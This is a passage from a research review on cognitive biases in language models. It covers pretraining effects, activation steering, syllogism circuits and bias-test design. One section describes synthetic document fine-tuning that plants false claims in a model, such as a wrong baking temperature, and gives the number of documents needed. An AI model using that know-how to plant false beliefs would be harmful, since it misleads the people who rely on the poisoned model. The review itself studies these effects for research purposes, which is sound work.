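| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
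|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. A program given no information about the models' training sorted them into two groups that matched their pretrained models, with two exceptions.

A silhouette of 0.104 is still small. On the 32 bias scores, models with different pretraining were on average about 12% farther apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. The scenario scores also group by instruction data to a statistically significant degree, so the tuning data does have some effect.

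The runs were noisy. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Even when averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the versions that the original developers had tuned. With a single training run, which is all that most studies can afford, this noise could easily look like an effect of the data.

Itzhak and colleagues also scored a second set of models, versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. These models also grouped by pretrained model. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so it might have preserved more of the pretrained model's behavior than full tuning does. The second set eases this concern because its developers had tuned all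 the parameters.

#### What differed between the pretrained models

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. This is much broader than claiming that skewed text is the source. T5 and OLMo learned from different text, but they also differ in size and architecture, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Architecture is a less likely explanation for Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in design. But their developers haven't published the training text, so nobody can say which difference in the text would be responsible.

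The experiment didn't vary any property of a corpus, such as how often it mentions an event or how favourably it describes a university. The paper lists the corpus's composition, wording, filtering and tokenization as possible causes to study in later research. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora, which would be a better test, but rejected it as too costly.

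For belief bias in particular, there is the further problem that the scores were near zero before tuning:

| | OLMo, before | OLMo, after | T5, before | T5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

These scores are for the original tuned versions, before any swapping. Itzhak and colleagues describe instruction tuning as making only minor adjustments, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.00 to 0.53. Their results better support the narrower claim that instruction tuning makes a large difference to a model's belief scores, but the choice between these two instruction datasets mattered less than the choice between these two pretrained models. They explain the low scores before tuning by assuming that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. This is plausible, but the experiment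 could not measure the latent bias.

OLMo's scores may reflect a greater reluctance to accept arguments about real things than nonsense, rather than an effect of belief. After tuning, it did worse on believable valid arguments than on valid nonsense, and better on unbelievable invalid arguments than on invalid nonsense. A model that accepted 60% of nonsense arguments and 20% of arguments about real things, regardless of logic or belief, would show the same pattern, scoring −0.40 on valid arguments and 0.40 on invalid ones. T5's two positive scores look much more like belief bias.

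When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models kept a negative score on valid arguments and most T5 models kept a positive one. So some behavior carries over from the pretrained models, but in OLMo's case it may be a tendency to answer "invalid".

### How much repetition it takes

Other researchers have changed how often a model reads a particular claim. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers then train a second model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

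Researchers trained versions of a model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a false claim. The model typically began to give answers that fitted the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, needed more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to a claim predicted success well, explaining about 60% of the variation across 24 claims on most measures.

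This is direct evidence that adding text can change what a model treats as true. Besides repeating the sentence, the model used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles only slightly lowered its acceptance of the claims.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B six false claims, then tried four ways of making it think longer or more rigorously, with almost no effect. Written reasoning removed most of the belief bias in Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogism test, but there the model could check the conclusion against premises in the prompt. A model recalling a baking temperature from memory has little to check its answer against.

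Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, so the model trained on each one more often. For the more plausible claims, repetition worked about as well as variety. For one of the least plausible, replacing 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered acceptance from 80% to 50%. Variety mattered more when the model had to apply a claim indirectly than when it had to answer a direct question about it.

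The 10,000 documents supporting the false claim all came from one description of an imaginary world, so they amounted to one source repeated thousands of times. The model treated them as much stronger evidence than that, a failure close to what Scholten and colleagues call metacognitive myopia. Accepting the claim isn't obviously a bias in itself, because a person who had read that many documents supporting it would probably believe it too.

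A side effect of the training looks more like availability bias. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the false claim when answering distantly related questions, much more often than the original model did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this. The proportion of recent training text devoted to a claim therefore seems to affect how readily a model mentions it, even when it is barely relevant. But this training was brief and covered one subject, and a corpus in which mentions of murders outnumber mentions of diabetes deaths by a constant ratio may not have the same effect.

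Facts that a model learns in training are also more stable than facts it reads in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with a model trained to accept any facts listed in its prompt. The second model gave up the facts more readily when a conversation partner challenged them. Corrections in a prompt may be similarly fragile, but the experiment didn't test this.

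### Errors that agree with one another

Real corpora usually contain both true and false claims about the same thing. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions 50% of the probability each.

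In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov then calculated the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

Measuring whether a model prefers the truth requires adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and ten wrong answers 5% each. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, but the model has no overall preference for the truth. Earlier research usually compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which would make this model look like a good judge.

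The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answers a 59.0% share when the errors were random. The smaller ones showed no such preference. When the errors followed one false rule, the largest model gave the correct answers a 48.8% share. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

These models had some resistance to scattered mistakes but almost none to a consistent one. That fits the cross-entropy argument, which predicts that a model will reproduce a false claim in proportion to its frequency. Two corpora with the same number of errors can therefore have different effects. If a thousand writers each get a fact wrong in their own way, a model may still learn the truth, but if they all repeat the same myth, the model can learn it as easily as the truth.

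Whether errors were predictable also affected larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters. Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers and changed only how they were selected for the corpus. When the selection followed a pattern the models could learn, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer in the corpus.

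Consistency explains only part of the result. Correct answers won narrowly, with a 55.6% share, against one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The tests also involve mathematics, where correct answers follow from general rules, whereas a corpus of separate facts about people or diseases has less of that structure.

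### Learning which sources to trust

Prestige could affect training in a similar way, if models learn more readily from some sources than from others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this with conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies in one style gave one set of details (birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer), and five in another style gave a different set. They tuned LLaMA2-7B on the biographies, then checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

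A model unaffected by style would choose each version half the time. LLaMA2-7B chose the newspaper version over the novel version 63.9% of the time and over the social media version 60.7% of the time. It chose correctly spelled biographies over poorly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. It chose the newspaper and scientific report versions about equally often. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just a result of the test matching the style of the training text.

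Li and colleagues suspected that models trust formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. They tested this with invented newspapers, so that the model could know nothing about them beforehand. Two groups of newspapers gave conflicting details about each person. For some people, the researchers added biographies in a neutral style, most of which agreed with one group. They then tested the model on other people, about whom the only information was one claim from each group.

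When the additional biographies supported the two groups equally, the model had almost no preference. When they supported one group nine times as often as the other, it clearly favoured that group's claims about the other people. It also learned to distinguish issues of the same newspaper by whether the issue number was above or below 1,000.

This is evidence against the strong claim that models treat all their training text as equally true. But the model learned to give more weight to sources that agree with the majority, which works well only if the majority is usually right. Where most outlets copy the same mistake, such a model would give more weight to the outlets that repeat it than to the one that checked. The model was also small and was tuned on these biographies only briefly, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

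Famous names had no clear effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) had suggested that models learn to favour documents that look reliable. Slocum and colleagues therefore rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. All three versions worked about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

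The two results may be compatible. In Li and colleagues' experiment, equal numbers of sources supported each of the contradictory versions, so even a slight preference could decide which one the model favoured. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every synthetic document supported the same claim, and there may have been so many documents that a famous name added little. A corpus in which prestigious and obscure sources disagree would be a better test of whether prestige matters.

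None of these experiments measures the halo effect, since the models only had to accept or reject claims. No published experiment seems to have changed how often or how favourably the training text mentions a university and then tested how the model grades work from that university.

### Evening out the data

If imbalance causes a bias, balancing the data should reduce it. Lin and Ng tuned their drug classifier on 2,000 examples of each label. On the test set, the model still mistook interactions for "no interaction" more often than for any other label, with one exception, the label for interactions that the text mentions without giving details. They suggest that "no interaction" still behaves like a majority class because its examples are the most varied.

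That may be right, but Lin and Ng also had to repeat some examples to balance the data, because every kind of interaction had fewer than 2,000. The rarest kind made up only 0.6% of the original data, or roughly 150 training examples, so the model trained on each of them about 13 times. Repeating examples evens out the counts but adds no new information about the rare kinds. The paper also reports only where the remaining errors fell and gives no content-free score for the balanced model, so we can't tell whether the default answer became less skewed.

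Li and colleagues had more success by changing how often other biographies agreed with each source. Their model had preferred newspapers to novels, even though both supplied equal numbers of biographies. The preference almost disappeared when they added neutral biographies that agreed with the two styles equally often. When the added biographies agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, the model preferred the novels. So a preference from pretraining can be reversed, at least for a small model and for facts it has only just learned.

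Evening out how often names appear can also help, as it did with the preference for familiar countries in Chan and colleagues' small models.

Giving the drug classifier equal numbers of examples for each label would create a new error. Four of the five labels are for interactions, so interactions make up 80% of the balanced data but 14.8% of the original. A model that learned the balanced rate would start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an interaction, about 23 times too high for sentences like those in Lin and Ng's test set. To correct a skewed dataset, a developer therefore needs to know the proportions in the cases the model will face, which are often unknown.

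## Evidence from inside the network

The experiments described so far changed a model's prompt or training and then looked at its answers. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change them, and see whether the answer changes. This can show how the believability of a conclusion or the frequency of a word affects a judgment. It seldom shows why the network came to work that way, because skewed web text and instruction tuning could produce the same internal patterns.

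### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each piece of the text as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. To find out how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave it syllogisms and recorded the activations just before it answered "valid" or "invalid". They then averaged the activations for each answer and took the difference:

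validity direction = mean activation before "valid" − mean activation before "invalid"

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) before "valid" and (1, 0) before "invalid", the direction would be their difference, (2, 1). Bertolazzi and colleagues found a plausibility direction the same way, by asking the model whether each of 1,056 statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", was true or false.

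Activations can differ between two groups without affecting the answer, so Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the effect of changing them. They ran the model again on the same prompts, adding the direction if the model had answered "invalid" and subtracting it if it had answered "valid". Because the prompts stayed the same, any flipped answer was caused by the change in activations. Steering flipped almost no answers when applied to early layers and nearly all of them when applied to late layers.

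### "Valid" and "true" point in similar directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions a and b agree:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had similarities of 0.48 to 0.64. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared validity with two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another. The similarities were 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

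Adding the plausibility direction also made models label arguments valid that they had labeled invalid, and adding the validity direction made them label false statements true. These additions flipped over 75% of answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, but at most about half in Qwen3-4B.

Part of the similarity between the directions may come from the answer words, which weakens this evidence. The model is about to write "valid" in one task and "true" in the other. These words have similar meanings, and the directions work in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word. The control tasks don't rule this out, because "harmless" is much further in meaning from "valid" than "true" is. Asking for neutral answers such as A and B, and swapping their meanings half the time, would be a better check.

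Bertolazzi and colleagues also grouped arguments by the model's answer instead of the correct one, to learn what the model treats as valid. But a biased model labels more arguments valid when their conclusions are believable. The published accuracies imply that 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. Its validity direction would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the network represented the two concepts separately.

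This mixing could contribute to the finding that models with closer alignment have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues used three wordings of each prompt, which gave 60 combinations of model and prompt, and left out three in which small models skipped the reasoning. The other 57 gave this relationship:

predicted content effect score = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity (+ 0.188 for direct answers)

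An increase of 0.1 in similarity raises the predicted score by about 0.06. The relationship is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its strength is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 1.01 for the coefficient. The 57 combinations also come from only three model families.

### The same alignment with less bias

Written reasoning removed most of the content effect but did not detectably change the alignment (p = 0.625). At a similarity of 0.6, the formula predicts a content effect of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 with written reasoning. These results seem to weaken the claim that alignment causes the bias.

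The two results are compatible if reasoning strengthens the model's signal of validity but leaves the weight of believability unchanged. Suppose a model answers "valid" when a total is above zero, and an unbelievable conclusion subtracts 2 from that total whether or not the model reasons step by step. If a valid argument adds only 1 when the model answers directly, the total is −1 and the model wrongly rejects the argument. If the argument adds 6 after step-by-step reasoning, the total is 4 and the model accepts it.

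The activations fit this account. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the activations for many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". When it reasoned in writing first, they formed tighter groups farther from the boundary. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only at the point just before the final answer, so they could not trace how the activations changed during the reasoning.

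The result also weakens the objection about grouping arguments by the model's answer. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, 53% of the arguments it classified as valid had believable conclusions, compared with 49% of those it classified as invalid. The two directions remained similar even though the groups were almost balanced, so a difference in believability between the groups can't explain most of the similarity.

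### Correcting the bias from inside

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a steering vector to reduce the bias. They took the average activation during the validity task, subtracted the average during the true-or-false task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect score fell from 0.348 to 0.072. With 384 test arguments, the remaining effect could be due to chance.

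The model's accuracy rose only slightly, from 81.62% to 82.21%. The vector therefore made its errors depend less on belief but barely improved its logic, whereas written reasoning raised its accuracy to about 95%. In Qwen3-14B, the vector lowered the score from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.70% for that model after steering, but this may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same figure for the unsteered model with written reasoning.

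Bertolazzi and colleagues describe this as disentangling validity from plausibility. But the vector contains every average difference between the two tasks, including that only one of them has premises, so it may work mainly by pushing the model further towards the task in the prompt.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a vector by subtracting models' average activation before wrong answers from the average before right ones. Adding this vector at a fixed strength helped six of eight small models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and its content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 100.

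Some of this improvement may have little to do with belief. Like SemEval's measure, theirs penalises a difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Valentino and colleagues found that steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the opposite direction improved it on invalid ones. Such a vector can correct a preference for answering "valid" or "invalid" without changing the influence of belief.

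Valentino and colleagues chose which way to steer separately for each argument, because no fixed steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. Their method, K-CAST, finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, checks whether most of them are valid, and steers the model towards that answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, and its content effect fell from 17.50 to 4.04. Qwen's content effect fell slightly, but its accuracy did not change.

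K-CAST uses the correct labels of the training arguments, so it effectively adds a second classifier that can override the model. Its success with Llama suggests that the activations contained better information about validity than the model's answers did. But Valentino and colleagues generated all the arguments from a fixed set of templates, so arguments with similar activations may simply share a template.

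Steering can also damage other abilities. Valentino and colleagues measured the perplexity of three steered models in English, Chinese and German. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased by 2% to 12%. Gemma 2 9B had the largest increases, and its accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. The other two models improved on that test by 3 to 4 percentage points.

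### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the components that carry out a syllogism in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it unfinished arguments such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "mortal" and "humans". To study the logic separately from beliefs, they started with arguments that used letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C."

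The researchers changed a term in the argument, copied activations from the original run into the altered one, and recorded which activations restored the original preference. This revealed a circuit, a small set of components that work together. Some components repeat the first premise and so favour B. Others detect that B has appeared twice and suppress it, and a third set carries C to the end of the sentence. The model therefore reaches the right answer by suppressing a repeated term rather than by applying a general rule of logic.

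Disabling the circuit made the model worse with both letters and real words. Kim and colleagues then kept the circuit and disabled the other attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The circuit alone was enough for letters and for true premises, but not for false ones, such as that all people are blond. The researchers suggest that beliefs stored in other heads interfere with the reasoning. This explanation is incomplete, because if those heads only interfered, disabling them should have made false premises easier.

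A test that changed only the subject gives clearer evidence. The choice between "mortal" and "humans" should not depend on whether the argument is about men or something else. In arguments written with letters, changing the subject had almost no effect on average. In arguments written with real words, it roughly halved the odds of the right answer over the wrong one, although the effect varied widely between arguments.

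The experiment covers only part of belief bias, because it did not test whether the model would reject an invalid argument. Accuracy was also lower with false premises in some models but not all. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 81% of arguments with true premises and 70% of those with false ones, but Pythia 1B, another small open model, did better with false premises (43%) than with true ones (31%).

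Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Medium had almost the same activation patterns after further training on argumentative texts, which suggests that the circuit came from pretraining. The result doesn't identify the texts responsible or show that the interference from beliefs has the same source.

### When random directions work as well

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers report that steering reduced bias by 26% to 32%, and that the biases have separable directions in the models' activations. Their control experiments cast doubt on what those directions represent.

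To find a direction in the model's activations, the researchers gave it the same question with either advice to trust a mental shortcut or advice against trusting it. A simple classifier could identify the advice from the activations with an average accuracy of 97.8%. But the classifier only had to distinguish two differently worded prompts, which it could do even if the advice had no effect on the model's answer.

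Huang and colleagues then compared each learned direction with 100 random ones of the same size. These are the average changes in the share of biased answers:

| Bias family | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, such as anchoring | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Order of the texts compared | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social stereotypes | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
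| Order of survey options | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the differences between learned and random directions was statistically significant, and the random ones did slightly better in three of the eight comparisons. Directions learned for one family also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that any large enough disturbance seems to lower the score, but argue that the learned directions capture something relevant to bias because they did slightly better overall.

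A steered model may avoid biased answers by failing to answer properly. In an early check with ten questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. Llama's bias fell most at strengths between 1.6 and 3.0.

Steering can also weaken a model's other abilities. Steering Llama at a strength of 0.1 reduced bias by only 5% to 9%, and changed its average score on 25 tests of other abilities by less than a percentage point. At the stronger settings used for Qwen, steering against judgment biases lowered its average score by 19.0 points and its score on the medical test MedQA by 50.5. Random directions would be a useful control for the belief-bias vectors too, but the belief-bias vectors left accuracy on syllogisms largely intact, so they can't have worked just by disrupting the model.

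*CogBias* does not test availability bias. It includes the halo effect only as one of 30 judgment biases that share a steering direction, so it can't show whether the halo effect has its own direction. It also reports that models told to avoid bias gave the same answer as in the control condition on 44.6% of halo-effect tests, down from 57.9% without that instruction. A direct internal test would find one direction for prestigious authors and another for good work, then check whether adding the first raises the score the model gives an anonymous paper.

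### Traces of text frequency

Researchers have found more direct traces of the training corpus in how models represent common words and facts. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public. The less certain the model was about the next word, the closer its predicted probabilities were to how often each word appears in that text.

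In the final layer, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that help control this. They raise or lower the score of each word w according to its frequency f(w):

new score(w) = old score(w) + c × log f(w)

This multiplies the word's probability by f(w) to the power c before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If c is 0.5, a word 100 times as common as another gains a tenfold advantage over it. If c is negative, rare words gain instead.

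When a model is unsure of the next word, guessing from overall word frequencies is sensible and reduces the cross-entropy penalty. It becomes a bias only if the model favours common words more than its uncertainty justifies. The behaviour of one neuron suggests that this happens. When the neuron is more active, it makes common words less likely, which brings the model's output closer to the corpus frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants. One neuron in a small model is weak evidence, and the frequency of single words is very different from the frequency of murders or famous physicists. Still, the result points to a possible mechanism for the preference for familiar output that McCoy and colleagues found.

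Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how often facts must appear before a model represents them in a simple form. For some relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, a single formula approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer:

activation for the answer ≈ W × activation for the subject + b

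The same W and b work for every country. Merullo and colleagues tested such a formula by using it to edit the subject's activations, for instance to make the model output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument. The share of edits that work measures how well the formula captures the relation.

Over 90% of edits worked once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether this happened early or late in training. The success rate of the edits correlated at 0.82 with the number of joint appearances.

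This is evidence that text frequency affects how a model stores facts, but it is a correlation, and a simple representation is not a bias. A model can also know a fact without representing it simply. After seeing examples, OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, even though each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average and just 44% of the edits worked.

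Merullo and colleagues also used these measurements to estimate text frequency without seeing the corpus. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an answer appears were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's answer probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 mentions when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. A better version could help researchers study availability bias in models with secret training data. It would be less useful for studying the halo effect, because it estimates how often a name appears, not how favourably people write about it.

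## How to test for a bias that comes from the data

A convincing test must show that a model's judgment is wrong and that skewed training text caused the error. The largest published test sets address only the first point, and some of their designs would miss a bias learned from text.

### What the large test sets measure

Malberg and colleagues chose their 30 biases by counting how often management researchers mention each one. They wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias, then had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 business decisions. The tested model picks an answer on a scale, and most scores come from this formula, with the sign set so that a positive score means the usual human bias:

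score = (treatment answer − control answer) ÷ larger of the two answers

Scores range from −1 to 1, and a program that answers at random averages about zero. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, but a rise from 70% to 80% scores 0.125, because the formula divides by the larger answer. Averages that ignore the sign are even harder to interpret. The random program scored 0.54 by that measure, while the 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41.

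In the availability test, the model estimates how likely some outcome is, and the treatment prompt adds a recent example of that outcome. GPT-4o scored 0.13. The test measures how strongly a model reacts to an example in its prompt. It can't detect a belief that comes from the training text, because the score is based on the difference between the answers with and without the example, and the belief affects both. Suppose years of crime reporting have led a model to put the chance of a burglary at 40% when it is really 5%. If the model still answers 40% after reading about a recent burglary, it scores 0, which would mean no availability bias.

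A positive score can also reflect good judgment. A forecaster who knows that 2 of 10 similar product launches failed, and then hears about another failure, should raise the estimate from 2 in 10 to 3 in 11, or from 20% to 27%. The test's scale has steps of 10 percentage points, so the 27% is rounded to 30%, which gives a score of 0.33.

The halo test has the same limitation. The model rates one attribute of something, and the treatment prompt adds a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute. The average score was 0.34, and all 20 models scored above zero. The test is closer to Thorndike's original idea than most tests that use university names, but the good impression comes from a sentence in the prompt, not from fame in the training text. The test also works only if the attributes GPT-4o picked are unrelated. Malberg and colleagues checked ten tests per bias by hand and found flaws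 in three of the 300. Their set of tests does not cover belief bias.

Huang and colleagues reuse these items in *CogBias*. Their separate family of tests for easily recalled events measures only the effect of the order of two texts, which has no obvious connection to text frequency.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, including availability but not belief bias or the halo effect. They varied the details and the amount of background, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers were biased.

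In one test example of availability bias, someone planning a trip remembers a friend's story about a turbulent flight that ended in an emergency landing. The model has to say whether flying or driving is safer, and "driving" counts as biased. A model might give that answer because of the story, or because its training text contains many accounts of plane crashes. Asking the same question without the story would help to separate these causes, but the test doesn't include that comparison and scores only the share of biased answers.

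In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Ten of the questions tested beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Newer and larger models answered these more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

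The other six questions tested preferences, such as the choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000. On these, the trend went the other way. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like, irrational answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. A single score for "cognitive bias" would hide these opposite trends.

Availability bias is an error of belief, so the first trend gives some reason to expect it to shrink in stronger models. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate, while training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like. They did not test either idea. They also used the psychologists' original questions, and larger models are more likely to have memorized the published answers.

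### Models that have read the test

*Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) argues that researchers need to check first whether a test that reveals a bias in people will reveal the same bias in a model. They often assume that it will. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues checked tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some ran opposite to it.

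This is a bigger problem for questionnaires than for experiments. A questionnaire relies on the model's description of itself, which may be wrong, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about what had influenced them. A syllogism test, or a set of essays with swapped names, measures the model's judgments directly.

Models' training data also includes material about many of the tests. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' knowledge of four popular questionnaires on personality, values and morals. When the most important word was removed from each item, the models filled it in correctly 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. GPT-5 could also choose answers to produce a requested score, missing by 0.1 points on average, compared with about 2 points for random answers.

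Some of this is understanding rather than memory. The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, but the wording of an item about being talkative is enough to link it to extraversion. When models tried to reproduce whole items from the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their attempts were on average no closer to the original than a generic definition of the trait. GPT-5's attempts were much closer, so memorization may be a bigger problem for stronger models.

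Rewording a question is a simple check for memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points. Some of the new wordings may have been harder, but a drop of that size could easily hide a small bias or be mistaken for one.

Contamination can distort the result of a bias test in either direction. A model that has read about Tversky and Kahneman's lists of names may avoid the error because it remembers that the sex with the less famous names was the larger group, or it may make the error because the subjects in the experiment did.

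Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found something like the second distortion in a test of conformity. In psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, actors all gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched another in length, and the real subjects went along with them about a third of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b never went along with the wrong answer when Bose presented a version of this as a routine task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt described it as a replication of the Asch experiment. With invented strings of symbols in place of lines, it did so 39.2% of the time. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

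The name "Asch conformity experiment" may have acted as an instruction, so this doesn't prove that the model was reproducing remembered results. Either way, a prompt for a bias test should not mention the experiment the test is based on.

Invented content makes memorisation less likely, but it can change what counts as a good answer. Bose also tested anchoring, in which a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. gpt-oss-120b ignored the number when it estimated real quantities, but followed it almost completely for quantities Bose had invented. Following the number may have been reasonable there, since the model had no other information.

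The test questions should be new, but the diseases, universities and beliefs in them should be real, because a model can't have learned a bias about an invented disease from its training data. Researchers can use invented examples if they also supply the training text.

### A procedure

The following steps work best with an open model whose training corpus is public, such as OLMo-2.

1. State the norm before running the test. Write down the right answer to each question and the reason it is right. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the model has to guess which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician, and it counts as biased if it picks the one in dress clothes over the one in overalls. They say that both are equally likely to be the therapist, but clothes are evidence of someone's job, so the supposed error looks like a sensible guess.

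2. Count the relevant text. A search index records where each phrase occurs, which makes it practical to count phrases in a corpus of trillions of words. People still need to check a sample of the matches, because a search for "stroke" also finds swimmers and golfers. For the halo effect, they need to sort the mentions into praise and criticism as well.

3. Match the items on everything except text frequency, as Rayeed and colleagues did when they compared uses and dangers of the same drug.

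4. Write new questions. Test a few on the model beforehand to see whether it recognises the experiment or can complete the wording from memory.

5. Add a control in which no bias should appear. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models the same number with two descriptions, once as the output of a random number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A sound judge should ignore the first but may use the second, so only an effect of the random number is clearly a bias.

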